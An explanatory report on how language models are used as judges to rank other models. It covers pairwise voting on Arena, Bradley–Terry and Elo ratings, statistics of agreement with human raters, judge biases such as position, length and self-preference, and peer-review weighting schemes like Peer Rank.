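# How language models grade one another, and how far their rankings match human votes

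## How model judges work and how agreement with people is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. An LLM judge is a language model used to score, compare or rank the answers of language models. Developers use judges to choose between versions of a product, and researchers use them to rank rival models, mostly because human readers are slow and expensive. Some judges work alone, others work in panels, and in some schemes the models under test grade each other. The usual way to test a ranking made by LLM judges is to compare it with one based on people's votes on the same models.

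### Votes between two answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice question or check a sum, but a request for a travel article or for advice on a quarrel has many good answers and no key. Older automatic measures score a text by the words it shares with a reference answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered these measures ineffective for open questions. They also objected that scores on standard tests hardly separated chatbots trained on human feedback from the base models they were built on, even though people strongly preferred the chatbots. So they chose to measure which of two answers to the same prompt a person would prefer.

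Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects such preferences from anyone who visits. The visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that visitors can also choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can pick a winner. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who can see the names beforehand do not count toward the ranking. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes essentially the same routine, with new models drawn after each vote.

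Chiang and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers instead of scoring each out of ten, because thousands of strangers cannot share a grading standard. Two people might give the same answer a seven and a nine, but each can still say which of two answers they prefer. The site draws some pairs more often than others. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models may appear more often, and the calculation reweights the votes to correct for this. Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes.

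### What the judge reads and what it returns

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues break an automatic ranking into four choices: the prompts, the judge model, the form of the judgment (which matters more than it may seem to), and the method that turns many judgments into a single ranking.

In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers to the same question, as an Arena voter does. Zheng and colleagues gave the model the question and two answers labeled A and B, told it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and asked for a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since ten models make 45 pairs for every prompt and a hundred make 4,950.

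In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of models. Zheng and colleagues expected these scores to miss small differences between good answers, and to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

Reference-guided judging adds a correct or model solution to the prompt and works with either format. It helps most when the judge might accept a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, presented in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Failures fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as the reference. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own but made a mistake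 when shown a wrong answer.

In a full ranking, the judge reads all the answers to a prompt and orders them from best to worst. A single ranking of ten answers implies all 45 pairwise preferences, and these cannot form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The drawback is a long prompt with many positions an answer can occupy, which is why Shi, Ma and colleagues tested judges on lists as well as pairs in *Judging the Judges*.

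Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality, and self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve.

Position bias has the simplest remedy of the three, which is to ask the judge twice with the answers swapped and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. The bias remains large in some models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from one half in 21 judges. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of the time when the Qwen model was the judge. The Qwen model also gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, so repetition alone would not have exposed the bias.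 Length bias was tiny in all 21 judges (a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict), though Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template and warn against reading too much into this result.

### From votes to ratings

Votes on pairs do not yet make a ranking, since most models meet different opponents. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score such that the difference between two scores predicts who wins. If A has score a and B has score b, then

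P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

or, turned around, a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose that 60% of voters prefer A to B. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If B leads a third model C by the same margin, the gaps add up to 0.81, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time even if the two have never met. A computer fits the scores by maximum likelihood: it searches for the set of scores under which the actual votes would have been most probable. Only differences matter, so one model's score can sit at any fixed number.

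Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve in other units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. One Bradley–Terry unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so the 60% example comes to roughly 70 points. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo had an Arena rating of 1217 and the June version of GPT-4 had 1153. With a 64-point lead, the newer model would be expected to win only about 59% of votes between the two, with ties split evenly.

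Elo and Bradley–Terry calculate ratings differently. Classical Elo updates both ratings after each game by a constant k times the gap between the result and the prediction, so recent games weigh more and the order of play affects the outcome. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS, which then ran the Chatbot Arena site, dropped Elo because it had the complete history of votes and most models do not change between games (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). It switched to Bradley–Terry, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, and got steadier ratings with more accurate margins of error.

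*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Bradley–Terry and Elo on Arena data. In cases where one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time and Elo 68%. But Elo was better at predicting matches it had not seen, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry.

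Each rating has a margin of error, and the margins of neighbouring models often overlap. Arena therefore shows a rank spread beside each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks the margins allow.

### Agreement on single votes

A judge's agreement with people can be measured in two different ways. Per-vote agreement is how often the judge and a person pick the same answer in individual comparisons. Rank correlation is how closely the judge's final ranking of models matches people's ranking. Writers often cite a result on one measure as if it also established the other.

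Per-vote agreement depends on how ties are treated. If A, B and tie all count as verdicts, a judge that guesses at random agrees with people about 33% of the time; if ties are left out, it agrees 50% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped, so leaving out ties removes the comparisons on which the judge was inconsistent. The figure that established GPT-4's reputation as a judge, more than 80% agreement with people, leaves out these ties. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. In the same data, the same judge's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for pairs of very unequal models.

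Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sides judged independently and each gave each verdict as often as it usually does. A value of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect.

Correcting for chance can appear to lower agreement sharply. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, have a kappa near 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but much of it comes from ties. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common outcomes, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%.

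In the 60% example, suppose first that everyone votes on the same two answers. Two voters chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A judge that imitates the public by picking A at random 60% of the time also agrees with a voter 52% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with 60% of votes. No judge that sees only the pair can do better, because the answers don't show who is voting. The judge that always picks A also ranks the two models correctly, even though it disagrees with 40% of votes.

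Kappa does not solve this problem. If the verdicts are recorded by model name, this judge's verdict is always "A", so expected agreement is also 60% and kappa is zero. If they are recorded as "left" and "right", with A on each side half the time, expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.2. Han and Kim (2026) used left and right in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, where five judges re-judged 4,000 Arena votes and the median kappa was 0.22. A judge that ranked the models perfectly would score about the same if every contest split 60–40, so a kappa this low cannot show by itself whether the ranking is good or bad.

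The 60% ceiling applies to a single pair of answers. On Arena, the 60% would be an average over many prompts, and on some of them nearly everyone may prefer B's answer. A judge that reads the answers can choose B on those prompts and agree with voters more than 60% of the time. The ceiling for a real judge is therefore higher than 60%, but one vote per prompt isn't enough to calculate it.

### Agreement on the order of models

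Researchers commonly use three correlation measures to compare whole lists. All three range from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, so it depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks, and one model ranked far from its proper place lowers it more than several small misplacements do. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of model pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides the result by the total number of pairs.

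The judge that always picks A shows why the choice among these measures matters. It gets the order right, but it gives A 100% of the wins where people gave it 60%, and the Bradley–Terry gap for an undefeated model is infinite. Unlike Pearson, Spearman and Kendall ignore this exaggeration.

Han and Kim computed kappa, tau and rho on the same votes for nine models, which form 36 pairs. The last column follows from tau.

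| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Pairs in the opposite order to the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 15 |

Rho is higher than tau in every row even though the rankings are the same, so a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another. Haiku and Sonnet produce dissimilar rankings despite having similar kappas. Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that model rankings would still agree with human rankings despite poor per-vote agreement, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. They also point out that Haiku's lead over the larger Opus means only that its preferences are closer to those of Arena's voters,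 which is good to the extent that the voters are right.

Like agreement on votes, correlation between rankings overstates how good a judge is when the models are easy to tell apart. If some models are plainly bad, any judge will rank them at the bottom, and that alone will produce most of the correlation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of LLM judges for search engines, found that the correlation with human rankings changed substantially when the comparison included only one family of systems.

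### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, graded judges by the rankings they produce. By Han and Kim's account, they found that a judge's quality on single verdicts can differ from its quality as a ranker. For example, suppose voters chose A's answer on 60 of 100 prompts and B's on the other 40, and two judges compare the answers to the same prompts.

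Suppose model A gives the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons with model B, and a judge gets 30% of verdicts wrong, whichever model wrote the better answer. These errors take 18 wins away from A and 12 from B, so A finishes with 42 + 12 = 54. Random errors at any rate below one half pull the result toward 50–50 but don't reverse it. They do increase the number of comparisons needed to rank the models. A 60–40 lead exceeds the usual 95% margin of error after about 100 comparisons, and a 54–46 lead needs about 600.

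The other judge makes fewer mistakes but favors B. It is always right when B should win, and it gives B a quarter of the wins that belong to A. It therefore makes 15 mistakes in 100 and agrees with 85% of votes, compared with the careless judge's 70%. A finishes with 45 wins and B with 55, so the judge with higher per-vote agreement puts the models in the wrong order. More prompts will only make that order look more certain. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which separates a judge's random instability from its systematic bias, stresses that running the same judge again does not help either.

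By this reasoning, the three biases distort the results to different degrees. Position bias pulls results toward 50–50, as careless errors do, provided each model appears equally often in each position. Length bias favors whichever model writes more. Self-preference always favors the judge's own model, and shuffling the answers doesn't remove it.

An error that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking, even if it is large. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks every student too low but still ranks them correctly. They had judges mark the trivia answers of nine models as correct or incorrect. The small model Mistral 7B agreed with people only moderately on single answers (66 out of 100 on Scott's pi, a statistic related to kappa), but its ranking of the nine models had a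 Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether the text contained the reference answer reached 0.99. The nine models were fairly easy to rank, since they ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that clean up after computer break-ins, reports the same pattern among three judges. The GPT judge was the strictest, but it was strict with every model, and the ranking stayed the same.

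In practice, model judges also make errors that favour one kind of system. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, LLM judges favoured search systems that relied on language models, and ranked all of them above a group of systems that human assessors had ranked higher.

Han and Kim's data contain both sorts of judge. They drew repeated samples of verdicts for the 23 pairs of models on which voters had a clear preference (60–40 or more). With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' choice on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes required samples of 50 or more on eight pairs. These two judges are steadier than human voters, rather like the judge that always picks A. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably reproduce the voters' choice on 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100.

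Luna's tau of 0.17 could have come from random errors rather than a bias towards certain models. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of ties and disagreement but with the disagreements scattered at random, and for all five judges the observed tau fell within the range that chance alone would produce. Nine models are too few for the ranking to distinguish biased errors from random ones. Han and Kim found the bias only when they compared how often each judge and the human voters had picked each company's models. Luna favoured Anthropic's far more than the voters did.

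## GPT-4 against human votes on MT-Bench and Arena

The claim that a language model can stand in for human raters usually comes from a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Those figures exclude roughly a third of the comparisons and come from a time when some competing models were very weak.

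### The questions and the raters

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories that run from roleplay to coding. Every question has two turns. In one question, the first turn asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and the second asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, and three much weaker models with 13 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA). LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions.

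The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They earned $20 for 20 questions and were told to use the tie button sparingly. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, but the questions were assigned at random, so a rater could easily get one outside their own field.

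Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 of the first 30,000 Arena votes. The sampled votes came from visitors at 2,114 IP addresses. GPT-4 judged each of the same pairs of answers twice, once in each order.

### Agreement with and without ties

The table gives the main results, with the MT-Bench figures for the first turn only. The last column follows from the published vote counts.

| Who agrees with whom | Ties counted | Ties dropped | Comparisons left after dropping ties |
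|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two raters, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and a voter, Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude and a voter, Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% |

On the second turn, with ties counted, people agreed with each other 67% of the time and with GPT-4 66% of the time.

The 85% agreement figure covers only the easier two-thirds of MT-Bench comparisons, because it excludes ties, including comparisons on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. On the excluded comparisons, GPT-4 and the human voters could agree only if both said "tie", and the counts imply that they did so about a third of the time.

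The bottom rows of the table show how much dropping ties can inflate a judge's score. With ties dropped, GPT-3.5 and Claude look nearly as good as GPT-4, but with ties counted they are ten points worse. Their verdicts were so often inconsistent that about half of their comparisons were excluded, and the rest presumably had an obvious winner. Zheng and colleagues also trained the small Vicuna model on 20,000 Arena votes, and it too scored much higher without ties (85.5%) than with them (56.8%).

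Counting ties is also unfair, because the raters saw each pair in only one order. Some of their votes would surely have changed after a swap as well, but nobody checked, so no human vote became a tie in this way. Agreement rates are therefore comparable only when they treat ties the same way. The gap between rates with and without ties persists in newer work. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, three judges agreed with people 49–69% of the time with ties and 58–77% without.

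### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

GPT-4's 85% agreement doesn't show that it judges better than a person, even though the figure for two human raters is only 81%. Zheng and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one-third. A judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two-thirds.

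In the 60–40 example, too, a judge that always picked the popular answer agreed with voters more often than they agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that individual votes matched the majority vote on the same question 90% of the time. This overstates the upper limit for a judge, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. GPT-4 predicts a rater's choice better than another rater does, but less well than the majority does.

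A fairer test measures how closely one person matches the rest of the group, and uses that as the benchmark for the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for three software tasks. In one, six raters graded how well commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. On messages where the raters disagreed, GPT-4's agreement with their median score was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.40. But a single rater compared with the median of the other five scored 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead came from comparing it with the group's median while comparing the raters with one another.

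Looking only at disputed items also distorts the comparison. Raters selected because they disagree will show low agreement, so anyone who played no part in the selection will look good beside them. He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, and that person appeared to beat the other raters by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had.

Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline on every task, although the gap on code readability was within the margin of error. Newer models didn't reliably do better. When judging how well commit messages gave a reason, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the old GPT-4 judge and 0.78 for a held-out person.

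When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This supports GPT-4's judgments less strongly than it seems to, because a fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong verdict.

### When the models are close

The 85% agreement rate is an average that includes pairs of models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 itself gave these two average scores of 8.99 and 2.61 out of 10. Unequal models are easier to tell apart, so agreement falls from nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs to about 70% for the closest.

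GPT-4's verdicts were also less stable when the models were closely matched. It gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, but only 67.5% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a close rival. So for two closely matched models, a third of the verdicts may become ties, and the rest agree with people perhaps 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Voters presumably also disagree more about close contests, which would explain part of the decline in agreement. But the headline figure is least informative about comparisons between the leading models, which matter most on a leaderboard.

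### Answer order, padding and wrong sums

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each first-turn question to get pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test is deliberately hard, and even a person would struggle to tell some of the answers apart. Order also affected GPT-4 much more on subjects where taste matters. In a breakdown by subject, it was consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding questions but only 42% of writing questions.

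To offset position bias, Zheng and colleagues judged every pair in both orders, which doubles the cost and produces many ties. Judging each pair once in a random order is cheaper, and over many prompts neither model gains from its position. They also tried adding three sample judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% and quadrupled the cost of the prompts, but GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same.

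The test for length bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the reworded items were pasted in front of the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on two. The standard judging prompt already told models to ignore length, so such an instruction evidently doesn't help much. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help either, because the padded answer is longer in both positions.

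GPT-4 showed a different weakness in the mathematics test, where it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 solved this correctly when it worked alone. When it judged two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but wrote that they add up to $295.

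GPT-4 still had 6 failures when told to solve the problem before grading, against 3 with reference-guided grading. It could see the candidates' answers while solving the problem, and it sometimes copied their steps, including the mistakes. Writing a reference solution separately avoids this. If the judge can't solve the problem, though, its own reference will be wrong too, and a reference is of little use for grading a poem.

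Zheng and colleagues also looked for self-preference but had too little data to tell whether the judges showed it. Later studies tested for it with better controls.

### Newer judges

Soumik (2026), another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges on 400 of the original MT-Bench comparisons. The highest agreement with the human votes was 71%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with swapped orders and a prompt that asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning. That figure counts ties, so the comparable 2023 figure for GPT-4 is 66%. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five points. The method mattered as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points from the same method and reached 69.5%.

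Soumik found almost no position bias in these judges, but tested them on pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that judges call identical answers a tie. Harder tests still show the bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the answers made verdicts inconsistent in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the small Llama 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order, and 794 of those favored whichever summary came second. Han and Kim's five judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 78.5% (GPT-6 Luna) to 89.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) of Arena comparisons.

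Length bias now differs by model. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models tended to prefer the longer answers, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges clearly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 such pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

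Smaller models that anyone can download do worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 of them on eight sets of human preferences, where guessing gives 50%. On MT-Bench, their average agreement with people was 63%, or 70% when each model's judgments were averaged over both answer orders. On Arena votes, the figures were 57% and 62%. On LLMBar, a test built so that the more attractive answer is the worse one, averaging over both orders lowered agreement from 48% to 46%, because it removed a position bias that had partly hidden the effect of length bias. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would have scored 80% on LLMBar.

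Large judges also have trouble matching recent Arena votes. Han and Kim left out human ties. On the 2,351 comparisons where three cheaper judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite) all gave a clear verdict, Han and Kim's figures imply that a judge matched the voter about two-thirds of the time on average, compared with 87% for GPT-4 on the Arena votes of 2023. The drop is probably because the models being compared are now closer in quality, as the 2023 results would predict, since today's judges are hardly worse than GPT-4 was. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena's own team, in which twelve models judged the comparisons behind 1,460 votes from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

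### Which task, and which people

Models and people agree about as often on longer work. DSArena is a site where people upload data, get two anonymous analyses and vote for one. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 of these pairs with no ties allowed. All three matched the users' votes 66–67% of the time. Users chose the analysis with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. The judges favoured analyses that made heavier use of software tools more than users did.

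In 37 pairs, the judges thought that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these cases, while users chose it in only 40.5%. The judges decided which report was more correct, and some users, who knew their own data, may have disagreed, so the gap does not necessarily mean that users put better figures ahead of correctness.

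Judges do better when the question is narrow, and this helps people as much as models, because a checklist leaves less room for taste. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts mark whether answers to professional questions met each written criterion. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.59. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used clearly defined labels and found that agreement between judges and people was within the range found among five experts.

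Even experts often disagree on open questions. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked people with graduate training to compare AI-written research reports. The LLM judge matched them 68% of the time, and they matched each other 58% of the time. If 70% of experts prefer one report in each pair, two experts agree 58% of the time, and a judge can match an expert at most 70% of the time, by always picking the more popular report. The judge may have been close to that limit, but with only 50 human judgments, the margin of error on its 68% runs from 54% to 80%. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with the majority of three experts on research plans, and GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the majority 75.3% of the time.

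How well a judge agrees with humans can depend heavily on which humans did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) used a collection of summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated. The same judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, and using a judge 64 times larger didn't eliminate the difference, so a weak judge can't explain it. Crowd ratings varied mostly with the article, while expert ratings varied mostly with the system that wrote the summary, which is what ranking systems requires.

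Even with expert raters, measured agreement depends on how their opinions are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A figure for agreement with humans means little without the task, the raters and the rule for ties.

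### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Repeated runs don't expose a judge's biases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 short answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average score of nine human raters, and Qwen's had a correlation of only 0.34. Llama's scores were off by 28 points on average, mostly because they were too high. Disagreement among the raters can't explain the gap between the judges and the humans, since the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is unusually high for ratings of this kind.

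Both judges are small and old, but current ones show the same pattern. Han and Kim ran about 500 of their comparisons three times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict each time on all of them, but its kappa with the human votes was only 0.30. Claude Opus 5.5, the most consistent of the five judges when the order of the answers was swapped, agreed with the voters less than Haiku did.

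## Peer Rank and PiCO: weighting each reviewer

Running one judge repeatedly does not remove its biases, but a group of judges may do better if their biases differ. In peer review, the models under test also act as the judges, so GPT-4 and a much weaker model may vote on the same pair of answers, and each vote needs a weight. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) sets these weights without human input, giving more weight to votes from models whose own answers do better.

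### From win rates to weights

In Li and colleagues' Peer Rank method, every model answers every question, then compares every pair of answers in both orders, including pairs that include its own answer. Five models produce 10 pairs of answers per question, and each model judges each pair twice, for a total of 100 verdicts.

Let W(r, c) be contestant c's win rate according to reviewer r, with a tie as half a win. All reviewers start with the same weight w, and the weights add up to 1. Each round has two steps:

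score of c = Σ_r w_r × W(r, c)

new w_r = (score of r − lowest score) / Σ_s (score of s − lowest score)

The first step averages the reviewers' win rates, using the current weights, to score each model. The second step turns these scores into the next round's weights, and the model with the lowest score always gets a weight of zero. The rounds continue until the weights stop changing.

Here is an example with three models and invented win rates.

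| Reviewer | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

C likes its own answers and thinks little of A's. The calculation then runs as follows.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.37 |
| Second | 0.46, 0.54, 0 | 0.72, 0.58, 0.20 |
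| Settled | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.74, 0.56, 0.20 |

With equal weights, B ranks first and C ranks last. C then loses its vote because it came last, and since C had rated A low, A moves into first place.

PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages, is circular in the same way, because a link counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked page. *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment* (Walsh, 2014) applied the idea to students who grade each other. In Walsh's version, the grades settle at an eigenvector of the table of grades, which is a list of numbers that changes only by a constant factor when multiplied by the table. Li and colleagues adapted Walsh's proof that the grades settle, but their proof omits the step that subtracts the lowest score, so it covers a slightly different procedure from the one they ran.

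The method assumes that better contestants are better judges. This is plausible when the models differ greatly in ability, since a model that can't solve a problem will struggle to grade it, but it is much less certain among good models. In Han and Kim's data, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with voters more than the larger Opus did. In a later experiment with a council of twenty models, skill at answering and skill at judging also differed.

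Li and colleagues got worse results when they discarded each model's votes on its own answers by fixing its weight on itself at zero. One possible reason is that the best contestant may also be the best reviewer, so excluding it from its own matches leaves them to weaker reviewers.

### Peer Rank against human annotators

The main test used Vicuna80, a set of 80 open-ended questions, with answers from five models. Three people compared each pair of answers, and Li and colleagues took the majority vote as the human verdict. The table gives Elo ratings, except for the last row, which is derived from the others.

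| Model | People | GPT-4 as only judge | Five judges, equal weights | Five judges, Peer Rank weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1236 | 1282 | 1165 | 1213 |
| Claude | 1127 | 1150 | 1104 | 1125 |
| Vicuna | 920 | 883 | 930 | 912 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 890 | 919 | 894 |
| PaLM-2 | 847 | 804 | 881 | 856 |
| Average distance from people's rating | | 34 | 38 | 14 |

The panel with equal weights already ranked the five models in the same order as humans did, so weighting the reviewers improved only the distances between the models' ratings. GPT-4 as the sole reviewer reversed one neighbouring pair, by seven points, and rated itself 46 points too high. The equally weighted panel rated GPT-4 71 points too low, and the weighted panel's rating was between those two.

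The final weights were 48.8% for GPT-4 and 37.7% for Claude, so these two reviewers largely determined the result. Applying the formula to the published win rates gives about 8% for Vicuna, 5% for GPT-3.5 and nothing for PaLM-2.

In a second test, with three models of similar strength, the weights did change the order. Equal weights put Zephyr, a small open model, first. Peer Rank put Vicuna first, as people did, but with a lead of 4 Elo points, compared with 58 in the human ranking.

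Agreement with individual human votes rose less, from 64.3% for GPT-4 alone to 67.3% for the weighted panel. On the close contest between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, GPT-4 matched people on 28 of the 80 questions, the equally weighted panel on 35 and the weighted panel on 37. With ties allowed, random guessing would match them on about 27. Most of the gain on this pair therefore came from having more judges, and weighting their votes added two more matches.

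The number of verdicts grows with the cube of the number of models, because each new model is both another contestant and another reviewer. Twenty models would need 7,600 verdicts per question. Li and colleagues suggest using only a few randomly chosen models, or the current top-ranked ones, as reviewers.

### Peer Discussion

Li and colleagues also let reviewers talk to each other. In Peer Discussion, two models first judge a pair of answers separately and explain their choice. Each then sees both reviews, and they discuss the answers for up to four turns, stating in each turn which one they now prefer. Li and colleagues prompt them to consider unsupported claims first, then whether the answer covers the core of the question, then coherence.

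The test set, LFQA, has 140 questions from Reddit forums where people ask for explanations. Experts judged which of two answers to each question was better, and the table shows how often the reviewers agreed with them. Each question accounts for 0.7 percentage points.

| Reviewers | First alone | Second alone | After discussion, first opens | After discussion, second opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
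| GPT-4 and Claude | 72.9% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 72.9% | 57.9% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
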